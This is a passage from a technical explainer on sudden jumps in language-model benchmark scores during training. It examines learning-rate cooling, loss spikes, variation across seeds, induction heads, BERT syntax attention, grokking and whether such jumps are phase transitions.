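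Marin, an open project that publishes records of its training runs, saw a similar pattern in a model with 8 billion weights. It compared the current weights with a running average of recent weights, which cancels much of the jitter. At a constant learning rate, loss on a set of web text was about 0.015 bits per byte higher with the current weights than with the averaged ones. The gap stayed fairly stable except when the learning rate or the data changed.

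Developers avoid using a low rate throughout training because it slows progress wherever the loss surface is nearly flat. For a second weight with h = 0.0001, 37% of the original distance from the minimum remains after 100,000 steps at a rate of 0.1, compared with 90% at a rate of 0.01. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) compares this to a river valley. At a high rate, the model bounces between the steep sides while it moves downstream. When the rate falls, the model sinks towards the river, and the loss begins to reflect how far downstream it has moved.

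### What happens to scores when the rate falls

The traditional cosine schedule lowers the learning rate gradually over most of the run. Many developers now hold the rate constant after the warm-up and lower it only near the end, in a phase known as cooling, annealing or decay. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) found that a constant rate followed by cooling over the last 20% of steps performed about as well as a well-tuned cosine schedule. With the newer schedule, developers also don't have to fix the length of the run in advance.

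On this schedule, much of the improvement comes at the end. In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 210 million weights for 26,400 steps and then cooled it for 6,600. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, dropped steeply during cooling. When they lowered the learning rate along differently shaped curves, the perplexity curves took similar shapes. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares three schedules. The run with the long constant phase had a higher loss until cooling began, then improved rapidly. All three runs finished with nearly the same loss and similar benchmark scores, so the sudden late improvement came from the schedule.

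Benchmark scores can jump in the same way. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 8.6 billion weights whose scores rose sharply when cooling began after about 10 trillion tokens. The rise was largest on GSM8K and on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The data mixture did not change at that point, so it can't explain the timing. The developers had also cooled side branches of the run that ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and scores rose quickly in each one. Developers can therefore trigger the rise at different points in training, so it does not mark a threshold in the model's development.

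Measured gains from cooling alone are often modest. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained on the same data with and without cooling. Cooling the learning rate to zero lowered the loss by 0.07 nats for a model with 1 billion weights and 0.11 for one with 8 billion. Average accuracy on seven multiple-choice benchmarks rose by only 0.5 and 0.8 points respectively. In a second stage of training on more carefully selected data, cooling added 0.1 and 2.1 points.

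In *WSM*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) continued training a model with 16.3 billion weights in two ways, using the same high-quality data. The best cooled checkpoint averaged 62.7 across a wide set of benchmarks, compared with 60.3 for a single checkpoint trained at a constant learning rate. The cooled checkpoint scored 3.2 points higher in programming and 2.4 points higher in mathematics.

Exact-match scoring can make the effect much larger. If the loss on each token of a ten-token answer falls by 0.07 nats, the chance of a fully correct answer doubles, for example from 20% to 40%, because e^0.7 is about 2. In multiple choice, the same change may not affect the order of the options. This could explain why the LLM-jp-4 scores rose most on tasks with long written answers, although the loss on answer tokens may have fallen less than the average loss.

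The gain also doesn't necessarily last through further training. After supervised fine-tuning, the models that Yano and colleagues pretrained without learning-rate decay scored 0.3 and 1.1 points higher than the best of those pretrained with it.

Changes in data during cooling can matter more than the cooling itself. Marin cooled its larger, 32-billion-weight model twice from the same checkpoint and with the same learning rates. For the second run, it replaced the mathematics data, added code and improved the shuffling. Marin reports a GSM8K score of 54.7% after the first run and 69.1% after the second. The first mixture had accidentally included GSM8K test questions, which Marin believes lowered the score because they were laid out differently from the test.

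The effects of learning-rate cooling and curated data also interact. In the *Index SLM* experiments, adding curated data over the last 10% of training gave the best result when it coincided with cooling from a constant learning rate, but slightly lowered the score under a cosine schedule. Subtracting the gain that cooling typically produces therefore won't isolate the data's contribution.

### When the rate goes up again

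Raising the learning rate brings the jitter back, so a score that rose during cooling can fall. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) describes a model that finds web pages for search queries. Its developers trained it in rounds, raising the rate again at the start of each. The share of queries for which the model put the right page at the top of its ranking fell by 4.6 points at the start of the second round and 3.6 at the start of the third, then recovered.

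Marin raised the rate of its smaller model tenfold after a long cooling phase. The loss jumped, then settled slightly below its level before the cooling, so the model had not lost its earlier progress. (Marin also changed the data at this point, which may account for some of the difference.)

Earlier in that run, Marin had cooled the model for 1,000 steps out of every 10,000 to check its progress. A graph that mixed cooled and ordinary checkpoints from such a run could show a series of spikes, with real rises and falls in score, while the model's underlying progress was steady. Cooling can also make some measurements worse. When Marin lengthened the cooling periods, the loss rose on several collections of social-media text. Unlike the training data, these texts ended in a space, and the cooled model gave that final space a lower probability.

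### What happens in a loss spike

The quadratic example also shows one way a loss spike, a sudden rise in the loss, can start. If ηh is greater than 2, the factor 1 − ηh is below −1, so each step overshoots the minimum by more than the one before. In Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, the effective learning rate can cross this limit even if η stays constant.

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients (the slopes g) and another, v, of their squares:

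v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².

It then moves the weight by −ηm/√v, leaving aside small corrections. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, trace loss spikes to the slow response of v:

1. While training goes well, the gradients shrink, so v shrinks too and the effective rate η/√v rises.
2. The effective rate crosses the stability limit, and the gradients begin to grow.
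3. The squared gradients are still smaller than v, so v keeps falling and the instability gets worse.
4. The loss shoots up, and the gradients become large enough to raise v.
5. The effective rate drops below the limit, and the loss recovers.

They tested this on the loss ½θ². With the usual setting for m, the predicted limit is η/√v = 38, and the loss spikes began at about that value for every learning rate they tried. In one run, v kept falling for about 60 steps after the instability began.

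The setting β₂ controls the delay. With no new gradients, v takes about 690 steps to halve when β₂ is 0.999, but only 14 when it is 0.95. Lowering β₂ reduced the number of loss spikes in a language model with 187 million weights. But the proof covers only a single weight, and Bai and colleagues expect that the shape of the loss surface also contributes in large models.

### How developers have handled them

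Bai and colleagues describe an early remedy for loss spikes, in which the developers of Google's PaLM model went back to an earlier checkpoint and skipped the batches that had set off the spike. On its model with 32 billion weights, Marin lowered the limit on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.2, capped unusually large updates and skipped suspicious steps, but these measures at best softened the spikes.

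Marin had tolerated the loss spikes because the loss usually recovered quickly, but after one spike it did not return to its old level. Rebuilding the optimiser's records and switching to another optimiser helped only briefly. Adding QK-Norm, which rescales the vectors that the attention mechanism compares, stopped the spikes. The change raised the loss at first, but it recovered within about 10 billion tokens.

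### How a recovery can pass for a new ability

Marin's accounts report the loss during these episodes, not benchmark scores, but we can roughly estimate how a score could change. If the loss per token on a ten-token answer is temporarily 0.1 nats higher, the exact-match score is multiplied by e^−1, or 0.37. A model that scored 60% would drop to 22% and then return to 60%. Someone whose first checkpoint came from the bottom of this dip would see a jump of 38 points.

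Such a coincidence is unlikely when checkpoints are far apart and recovery is quick. Marin's batches held about 34 million tokens, so 10 billion tokens took about 300 steps. With checkpoints 20,000 steps apart, the chance that one lands in a given 300-step dip is about 1.5%. A checkpoint is more likely to land in a dip if recovery is slow or incomplete. In either case, the remedy is to test a checkpoint from before the dip. If it scores as well as the one after the recovery, the model has regained an old ability.

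### Can instability help a model generalise?

An unstable stretch of training might also move the weights into a better region of the loss surface. Bai and colleagues raise this possibility. They distinguish neutral, benign, malignant and catastrophic loss spikes in transformers, but say that telling them apart precisely is still an open problem.

An improvement after a loss spike is weak evidence that the instability caused it. The model might have improved anyway, and a high learning rate both makes instability more likely and speeds up progress in flat directions. Marin's model kept learning after its loss spikes had stopped, so spikes are not necessary for progress. A better test would train two copies from the same checkpoint and suppress the instability in one. Bai and colleagues suppressed a loss spike in a small network by enlarging the constant that Adam adds to √v.

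### Matching the jump to the training logs

The easiest check is to plot the score, the learning rate, the gradient norm (the overall size of the gradient) and the size of the weight updates on the same time axis. If the learning rate was constant before, during and after the jump, lowering it did not cause the jump. Checking for instability requires logs from every step. In Marin's larger run, bursts in update size always came before the loss spikes, and checkpoints thousands of steps apart would miss most of the bursts.

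The batch size should be plotted on the same graph, because larger batches give less noisy gradients and so can act like a lower learning rate. Liu, Kawahara and colleagues quadrupled the batch size of their 8.6-billion-weight model at 6.3 trillion tokens, when they also changed its data mixture, so a jump at that point would have had at least two possible causes.

Restarts matter because a developer may discard part of a run and repeat it with other settings. A curve joined across the restart can then place checkpoints from different training histories side by side. Recording the loss on held-out text also helps. Poor shuffling had grouped similar texts together in Marin's training data, which made its training loss shift abruptly near step 190,000 while its validation loss stayed steady.

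### Cooling both checkpoints equally

If the logs leave cooling or jitter as a possibility, the researcher can start a branch from each of the checkpoints before, at and after the peak. All branches should restore the saved optimiser state, train on the same data in the same order, and lower the learning rate to the same final value over the same number of steps. Suppose the original scores were 30%, 62% and 31%. The cooled scores might then show one of these patterns:

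| Before the jump | At the peak | After the fall | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 63% | 62% | The model had the ability throughout, but jitter hid it at two checkpoints |
| 31% | 62% | 61% | The model gained the ability at the jump and kept it, though jitter later hid it |
| 31% | 62% | 33% | Jitter explains neither the rise nor the fall |
| 31% | 32% | 32% | The state at the peak was too fragile to survive the cooling |

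Cooling only one checkpoint and applying a standard correction to the others would be less reliable. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) found that the improvement in loss from cooling varied with model size, training length, learning rate and batch size, and that larger models gained more. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports a nearly constant improvement of 2.45%, but for models that generate text by a different method.

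Cooling usually preserves the order of competing runs. In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026), small models with different warm-up lengths mostly kept their ranking by loss after 5,000 steps of cooling, with exceptions at high learning rates and some branching points. The order can depend on how long cooling lasts, though. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares two models with 135 million weights, one trained with weight decay and one without. The model with weight decay was still behind when cooling took up the last 10% of the run, but overtook the other when cooling lasted longer.

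For a short spike, a long cooling phase creates the opposite problem. If the spike lasted 1,000 steps, a branch that trains for another 50,000 shows where the model was heading more than what it could do at the peak. In the quadratic example, the jitter takes about 1/(2ηh) steps to die down after the rate drops, so the steepest directions settle first and even a brief cooling removes some of it. Running both a short and a longer version would show whether the answer depends on the length. (If neither is affordable, merging neighbouring checkpoints is a rough substitute, since Tian and colleagues found that merged models scored close to cooled ones at several points in a run.)

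Each branch also learns from its extra training. Training a second branch from each checkpoint on the same data, but at the original learning rate, measures how much of the change comes from this extra training. If a checkpoint from before the jump scores 30% and both of its branches reach 60%, the extra training taught or restored the ability, and the lower learning rate had little effect.

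## Does the jump recur in other runs, and what changes inside the model?

If noise, scoring, training data and the optimiser cannot explain a jump, the model itself probably changed. Retraining it with another seed shows whether the jump was peculiar to one run, and comparing the model's internal workings before and after the jump can show what changed. Both kinds of evidence take substantial resources to gather, so most of it comes from small models.

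### Runs that differ only in their seed

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 models of each size, each with a different seed. At many sizes, the accuracies formed two clusters, one low and one high. As the models grew, the share of runs above 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually, and so did the average accuracy of those runs, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Someone who trains only one model of each size will usually get something close to the most common result, and so will see a leap.

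With only one run per model size, a curve can also look smooth by chance. On a counting task with 250 seeds, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose accuracy jumped between two neighbouring sizes and another whose accuracy rose almost in a straight line. The same seed produces unrelated starting weights in models of different sizes, so each curve connects separate random draws.

Suppose the chance that training succeeds is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes, and that a successful model scores 90% and a failed one 0%. The average score over many seeds then rises evenly, from 9% to 27%, 45%, 63% and 81%. If only one model is trained at each size, there is a 57% chance that scores jump once from 0% to 90% and stay there. There is a 41% chance that at least one model scores lower than the next smaller one, even though the chance of success rises with size.

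The models still formed two clusters when the researchers scored each answer by the highest loss on any of its tokens, a continuous measure, so exact-match scoring did not create the clusters. The researchers also found a real threshold in model size. The high cluster was absent at the smallest sizes and appeared suddenly once the network had three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer. Some runs succeeded at that size, but success became the usual outcome only well above it.

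Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues imitated separate runs by making 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open model with half a billion weights, each with new random values in its last attention layer and output layer. They continued training each copy on news text mixed with MMLU practice questions. When practice questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored close to 0%. At 10%, some copies scored near 0% and the rest scored 25% or above. Beyond 20%, all of them scored around 25% or higher. The low-scoring copies had failed to produce valid multiple-choice answers, so the split mostly reflects whether a copy had learned the answer format. The split also appeared in the loss on the test answers, but the distribution of ordinary training loss across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak.

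A low-scoring cluster can also contain models that learned a different rule. In another experiment, models turned statements into questions, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?". Moving the main auxiliary verb and moving the first one both fitted the training examples. On sentences where the two rules give different questions, most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently moved the first auxiliary.

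### How an average over seeds hides a jump

These experiments varied the size of the model or the mixture of data. The same effect occurs within training when runs acquire an ability at different times. Suppose that four runs each jump from 10% to 90%, one after another:

| Training step | 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 | 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
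| Run B | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Run C | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Run D | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| Average | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The average across runs climbs steadily, although no run ever scored 30%, 50% or 70%. Plotting each run separately avoids this problem, because averaging hides the jumps in individual runs. Aligning the curves at their steepest rises before averaging them is riskier. Every noisy curve has a steepest rise, so this method can create a jump where none exists.

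Baherwani and colleagues found this kind of scatter in the Pythia models, using ten seeds at each size. In one task, the prompt contained a string running from 1 to 9, followed by the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to do this by the end of training, but some seeds of the smaller models never did. Larger models made the jump earlier on average.

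The researchers found each jump with a binary search, which repeatedly tests the middle checkpoint of the remaining range and discards one half. This takes about eight tests instead of 154, but it works only because these models never went back to a wrong answer. A binary search could miss a temporary spike in ability, so anyone looking for one has to test every checkpoint.

A jump that does not recur may still have been real. If only 30% of seeds acquire an ability, there is a 34% chance (0.7³) that none of three repeat runs will show it. A jump that recurs at exactly the same step in every run may be caused by a data order or learning-rate schedule that the runs share. Repeating the run with the data in a different order helps separate these causes, because a jump caused by one batch of text should move with that batch.

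### The order in which skills appear

Skills can appear at unpredictable times but in a fairly predictable order. Liu and colleagues compared this order across all 45 pairs of ten models and found a mean rank correlation of 0.81. The lowest correlation for any pair was 0.64, between a Pythia model with 410 million weights and an OLMo 2 model with 13 billion. Two 7-billion-weight models, one trained on a code-heavy mixture and the other mainly on ordinary language, had a correlation of 0.87. Copying came first, followed by simple string edits and finding facts in a passage. Logic and world knowledge came later, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last.

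These figures depend on the method. Skills that a model never acquired shared last place, which makes two models that failed the same hard tasks look more alike. The choice of threshold matters even more, and when it was half of each model's own best score, the mean correlation was only 0.53. The researchers argue that a weak model can reach half of a very low best score without being able to do the task.

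Liu and colleagues also built some tasks by combining simpler ones, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalizing it. In 54 of 76 cases, models learned the combined task no earlier than its parts. In 19 they learned it before one part, and in three before both. If a model suddenly becomes able to translate and reverse words but still cannot do the translation step alone, it is worth checking for a leak or a shortcut. But with 22 exceptions in 76 cases, the order alone cannot show that there is one.

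### How two attention heads copy a pattern

Repeated training runs show how regularly a jump recurs, but not what causes it. Researchers understand one mechanism especially well, a pair of attention heads that lets a model continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for each position in the text, and every layer adds information to it. Attention heads move information between positions. At position i, a head computes a query vector qᵢ. At each position j up to i, it computes a key vector kⱼ and a value vector vⱼ. It then gives position j the weight

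aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ),

leaving aside a scaling constant, and uses the weighted sum Σⱼ aᵢⱼvⱼ to update the vector at position i. The weights aᵢⱼ form the head's attention pattern, which determines where the head reads. The values determine what it picks up there.

Suppose that a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later the word "Mrs" again, and treat each word as one token. The model can then predict "Dursley" as follows:

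1. At the first "Dursley", a previous-token head in an early layer attends to the position before it. It adds to the vector at "Dursley" the information that "Mrs" came just before.
2. At the second "Mrs", an induction head in a later layer computes a query that matches keys containing the information "Mrs came just before".
3. The key at the first "Dursley" matches, so the induction head attends to that position.
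4. The head copies the identity of the token it finds there, which raises the probability of "Dursley" as the next token.

The second step uses information that the first one stored, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two layers for this. The mechanism works just as well on random tokens, because it does not depend on knowing the name beforehand. Researchers can therefore find induction heads by feeding the model a random sequence twice in a row and measuring how much attention each head pays to the token that followed the current one in the first copy.

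### The evidence that these heads form abruptly

Olsson and colleagues used this measure in 2022 and found that some heads went from almost no such attention to a great deal during the same window in which the gain from a longer context rose. The models' predictions also changed as one would expect from the mechanism. In the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at predicting phrases that had occurred before, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because both earlier uses of "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley".

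That both changes happened together does not prove that one caused the other, so the researchers also altered the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head could mix the key at a position with the key before it:

kⱼ ← σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁,

where σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. This does the previous-token head's work in advance. One-layer models, which otherwise never gain much from a longer context, now did so, and deeper models made the transition earlier.

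The researchers also removed individual heads from small models after training. In those made only of attention layers, almost all of the gain from context came from the induction heads. They had no such tests for their largest models, where the evidence is mainly that the induction heads and the jump appear at the same time. They suggest that the window in those models may instead be when a model learns to combine the work of several layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible.

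*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports a more controlled case, in which a small transformer had to label an item using two labelled examples in its prompt. It first learned to guess between the two labels in the prompt, out of five in all. Then, as induction heads formed, the loss suddenly fell almost to zero and accuracy reached 99.99%. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had contributed directly to the output. After the jump, cutting that direct route lowered accuracy by only 0.01 points, so by then the second layer was producing the answers.

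### What sets the timing

The window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is not universal. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of sequences in a batch, B, and the number of tokens in each sequence, C. They found that induction heads begin to form after about

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

training steps. Multiplying by B × C converts steps to tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 128 such sequences, it gives about 1,300 steps, or 170 million tokens. The larger batch therefore moves the transition earlier on an axis of steps and later on an axis of tokens.

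The predicted and observed times at which induction heads formed had a correlation of 0.986 across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, and model size made no significant difference. The researchers repeated six of their settings with two more seeds, and the timing hardly changed. In the copying task of Baherwani and colleagues, by contrast, the jump came at widely different steps. An ability can therefore appear unpredictably even if it uses mechanisms similar to one that forms on a regular schedule.

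Whether induction heads form also depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text in which they controlled how often the first token of an earlier pair recurred and how often the same second token then followed. Induction heads formed when 10% of tokens were such recurrences and the same second token followed 90% of the time, but not when the two figures were swapped, even though both texts contained equally many repeated pairs. The repetition apparently has to be reliable for induction heads to form. A change in the training data could therefore trigger an internal change, in which case both explanations of the jump would be correct.

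In the original OLMo models, the heads had probably formed by the first public checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens of training. Aoyama and colleagues also noticed that the attention measure rose slightly before accuracy on a copying test did. Accuracy changes only when the right token becomes the most probable one.

### Abrupt learning of syntax in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) found a longer delay between an internal change and the ability that followed it. They studied BERT, an older type of language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. In a trained BERT, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations, such as the link between a verb and its object. The researchers measured this specialisation by treating the attention patterns as predictions of the grammatical links in a sentence and comparing them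 with links that linguists had marked.

In all three of their runs, this score rose sharply over a brief window, then levelled off. The loss fell steeply at the same time and kept falling. Shortly afterwards, the models' accuracy on BLiMP, the test of choosing the grammatical sentence in a pair, also began to rise sharply. The whole drop in loss took 20,000 to 30,000 steps. The jumps remained when the researchers used continuous scores, so a threshold in the scoring rule did not cause them.

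To find out whether the attention structure caused the grammatical ability, Chen and colleagues interfered with it during training. They added a term to the loss:

L = L₀ + λ Σ γ(x, y).

L₀ is the ordinary loss, and γ(x, y) is the largest attention weight between two grammatically linked words. A positive λ penalises attention between such words, and a negative λ rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

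| Treatment of the attention structure | Loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Under constant suppression, neither the attention score nor BLiMP showed a clear jump. The seven-point drop on BLiMP is about two standard errors, so its size is uncertain. General damage to the model is unlikely to explain the drop, because the models with encouraged structure had a much higher loss but kept their grammatical accuracy. The extra structure in those models also did not bring more ability. Even the suppressed models scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, so they must have handled part of the grammar in other ways.

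Briefly suppressing the attention structure was harmless or slightly helpful. After longer suppression, the structure never made its jump, even once the researchers lifted the penalty. Results were worst when they lifted it in the middle of another transition, which began at around step 6,000 in the suppressed models. Whether a jump occurs can thus depend on what the model learned shortly before, which may be one reason runs with different seeds diverge.

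### Moving attention patterns from a later checkpoint to an earlier one

Retraining a large model with an altered loss is rarely practical. Baherwani and colleagues instead used patching, which needs only two saved checkpoints. They took the first checkpoint that gave the correct answer and the one before it, normally 1,000 steps earlier, and ran both on the same prompt. For one attention head at a time, they replaced the earlier model's attention pattern with the later model's. If S is the earlier checkpoint's table of attention weights, S′ the later checkpoint's, and V the table of values, the head's output changes from SV to S′V. The values and everything else in the network still come from the earlier checkpoint.

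They ranked the heads by how much replacing each one's pattern raised the probability of the correct token, then replaced the patterns of the top 16 together. They left out heads that had merely shifted attention to the first token of the text, as inactive heads often do. This restored most of the ability in the earlier model. Replacing fewer patterns restored less, so no single head was responsible.

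The attention patterns made sense for the tasks. On the copying task, one head had changed from spreading its attention almost evenly to attending to the previous token, and another had begun to attend to the token it should copy. Three more tasks gave similar results: repeating a word from earlier in the prompt, continuing a numbered list, and naming the recipient in a sentence about John and Mary. On the last task, a head that had attended mostly to "John" switched to "Mary", the correct answer.

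The experiment shows that the earlier checkpoint could produce the answer with its own values and later layers once it had the right attention pattern. That pattern was the missing part, and no scoring rule could create this difference between the two models.

Patching does not rule out other learning in those 1,000 steps or explain why the patterns changed when they did. In a copying task, the new pattern also points directly to the answer, so the patch solves the hardest part of the problem for the earlier model. Because the researchers chose the 16 heads by their effect on a particular prompt, some may matter only for that prompt. When they compared the top heads for different copying prompts in seven models with 410 million weights, the average overlap was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for heads chosen at random, and the overlap in one model was barely above chance.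 A fairer test would choose the heads on one set of prompts and patch them on another.

Chen and colleagues raise a broader objection to experiments on finished models. Removing a component may harm a model only because the removal disrupts the rest of the model, even though the model could have learned the task without that component. Only an intervention during training can show whether the component was necessary for learning.

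Baherwani and colleagues carried out such an intervention on artificial data. They trained a one-layer network to compute 16 output bits. Each output bit indicated whether three particular input bits contained an odd or even number of ones. The loss on each output bit stayed flat and then dropped suddenly. In the case they examined most closely, two attention heads focused on the relevant inputs at the moment of the drop. When the researchers pushed the attention towards the correct inputs from the start, the plateaus disappeared and the network learned almost at once. In this task, learning which inputs to attend to was the slow part. The experiments on Pythia suggest the same for simple language tasks, but the largest model had only 410 million weights, and no comparable test exists for a task like solving word problems.

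### Gradual progress beneath grokking

Grokking is the best-known case of a score that jumps while the network's internals change gradually. In grokking, a network suddenly generalises to new examples long after it has fitted its training examples. The standard example is addition modulo a number p, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 = 2 when p = 12. The network trains on some of the possible sums and is tested on the rest. Accuracy on the training sums soon reaches its maximum, while accuracy on the test sums stays near chance for a long time before rising sharply.

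Barez and colleagues summarise work that took apart such networks after they had generalised. The networks performed the addition with trigonometric identities. Trigonometry suits the task because numbers on a clock correspond to angles. If w = 2π/p, each number a has a cosine cos(wa) and a sine sin(wa), and

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

A similar identity gives the sine, so a network can find the angle of the sum by multiplying and adding. Angles repeat every 360°, so the sum wraps around without an extra step. On a 12-hour clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. They add up to 420°, which is the same direction as 60°, the position of 2.

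Once researchers understood the finished mechanism, they could define a progress measure, a number computed from the network's internals that rises as the mechanism forms. They applied it to earlier checkpoints and found that the mechanism had been growing throughout the plateau. Test accuracy jumped when the mechanism was complete and the network was removing the components that had memorised the training examples.

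A simplified calculation shows how a general mechanism can grow steadily without changing the network's answers. Suppose that on an unseen sum the general mechanism adds g to the raw score of the correct answer, while the memorising components add m to the raw score of a wrong answer. If these are the only two candidates, the correct answer has a probability of 1/(1 + e^(m − g)). With m = 6, raising g from 0 to 4 lifts the probability only from 0.002 to 0.12, so the network still gives the wrong answer. If m then falls to 0 while g stays at 4, the probability rises to 0.98 and the network gives the correct answer.

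A continuous score would not have revealed this progress, because the test loss also stays high during the plateau and then falls sharply. The progress measure revealed it only because researchers had already learned what to look for by studying the finished network. This does not show whether such measures can forecast a jump.

Grokking is also a poor model for much of what happens in pretraining. The networks in grokking experiments go over a small dataset many times, often with strong weight decay, and Barez and colleagues say that nobody has shown that the quantitative results carry over to large language models. Baherwani and colleagues add that in grokking, the training loss levels off long before the network generalises, whereas in their experiments it drops at the jump.

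### When the internal change is gradual

Gradual internal changes can also produce sudden improvements outside grokking. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads slowly took on induction-like behaviour. The heads' contributions were largely additive, and their total produced the sharp transition. Suppose the correct token's logit lead over its only rival starts at −3, and 12 heads each gradually add up to 0.5 to it. Together they raise the token's probability from 0.05 to 0.95, but one head alone would raise it only to 0.08. A researcher who examined each head separately would see only small changes, even though the model's answer had changed from wrong to right.

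In BERT and Pythia, by contrast, the attention patterns themselves seemed to change abruptly. As with scores, how abrupt the change looks depends on the spacing of the checkpoints. When Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps (about 2 billion tokens) apart, a change that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous.

An abrupt change in behaviour may therefore come from an abrupt or a gradual internal change, and the new ability is equally real either way. For a spike, it is more useful to know whether the internal measure falls when the score does. If it does, the model has probably lost the mechanism, as some models lose their induction heads. If the measure stays high while the score drops, the mechanism is still there, but something else is overriding it or keeping it from affecting the answer.

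## Is it a phase transition in the physicist's sense?

Many researchers call an abrupt change in a network a phase transition. In physics the term implies several measurable properties, and a single steep curve cannot establish them. A new ability can be real without these properties, but a jump that has them may follow known laws, which could help researchers predict when it will happen.

### What physics requires

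At a fixed pressure, water boils at one temperature, where its density drops abruptly. Density is the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the two phases. Temperature is the control parameter, and the boiling point is its critical value.

The change must also sharpen as the system grows. Suppose a system has N parts and two states, and each part adds x to the log-odds of the second state, where x is the distance of the control parameter from its critical value. The probability that the system is in the second state is 1/(1 + e^(−Nx)). This rises from 10% to 90% as x increases by 4.4/N, which is 0.044 for 100 parts and 0.00044 for 10,000. Only an infinite system would switch at a single point, so physicists check how their measurements change with system size. If the curve stays rounded no matter how large the system gets, they call the change a smooth crossover.

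In a first-order transition, such as boiling, the order parameter jumps between two distinct states. The two states can coexist at the critical value, as droplets and vapour do. A first-order transition can also show hysteresis, where the system switches at one value when the control parameter rises and at another when it falls. *Hedgehog lattices induced by chiral spin interactions* (2025) reports both signs in a model magnet. The energy had two preferred values near the transition and followed different curves during heating and cooling. In a continuous transition, the order parameter grows from zero without a jump, and its fluctuations near the critical value increase with system size.

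In machine learning, Barez and colleagues apply the term "phase transition" to any qualitative shift in a model's behaviour or internal workings, whether or not the shift is discontinuous. The control parameter is often training time, an awkward substitute for temperature. An experimenter can hold water at 99 °C until it settles, then heat or cool it, but cannot run training backwards to look for hysteresis.

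### How smooth learning can look abrupt

Let a be the strength of a skill, from 0 to 1, and suppose it grows according to

da/dt = k·a(1 − a).

The solution is an S-shaped curve, a(t) = 1/(1 + ((1 − a₀)/a₀)e^(−kt)), where a₀ is the starting value. If a₀ is one in a million, the skill reaches 50% after about 13.8/k, but the rise from 10% to 90% takes only 4.4/k. With k equal to 1 per 1,000 steps, the skill stays below 1% for the first 9,200 steps. Someone who tested checkpoints every 5,000 steps would see 2% at step 10,000 and 77% at step 15,000.

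Nothing special happens at the moment of the rise. Throughout the flat stretch, a grows by the same percentage at every step, which would be visible on a graph of ln a. The curve has the same form as the one for the physical system, with kt in place of Nx. But the physical curve narrows as N grows, while the width of this one depends only on k. One curve from one model cannot distinguish them. (A smaller starting value also makes the curve look steeper on a graph of the whole run. Starting from one in a trillion doubles the wait to 27.6/k but leaves the width of the rise unchanged.)

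Learning curves take this form when the parts of a skill reinforce one another. Suppose a skill needs two parts with strengths u and v, such as a previous-token head and the induction head that uses its output. Let the strength of the skill be a = uv and the loss ½(1 − uv)². Gradient descent with a small learning rate η then gives

du/dt = ηv(1 − uv) and dv/dt = ηu(1 − uv).

Each part improves at a rate proportional to the strength of the other, so both improve slowly while both are weak. If they start equal, da/dt = 2ηa(1 − a), which is the equation above with k = 2η. A skill with only one part would follow da/dt = η(1 − a), which is fastest at the start and has no plateau.

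Barez and colleagues describe the same behaviour in deep linear networks, simplified networks that researchers can analyse exactly. If a pattern in the data has strength s, the equation becomes da/dt = 2ηa(s − a), so a pattern half as strong takes about twice as long to learn. The network learns patterns one after another, slowing between them near saddle points, where the gradient almost vanishes. It is still uncertain how far this account applies to realistic transformers.

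### Grokking as a first-order transition

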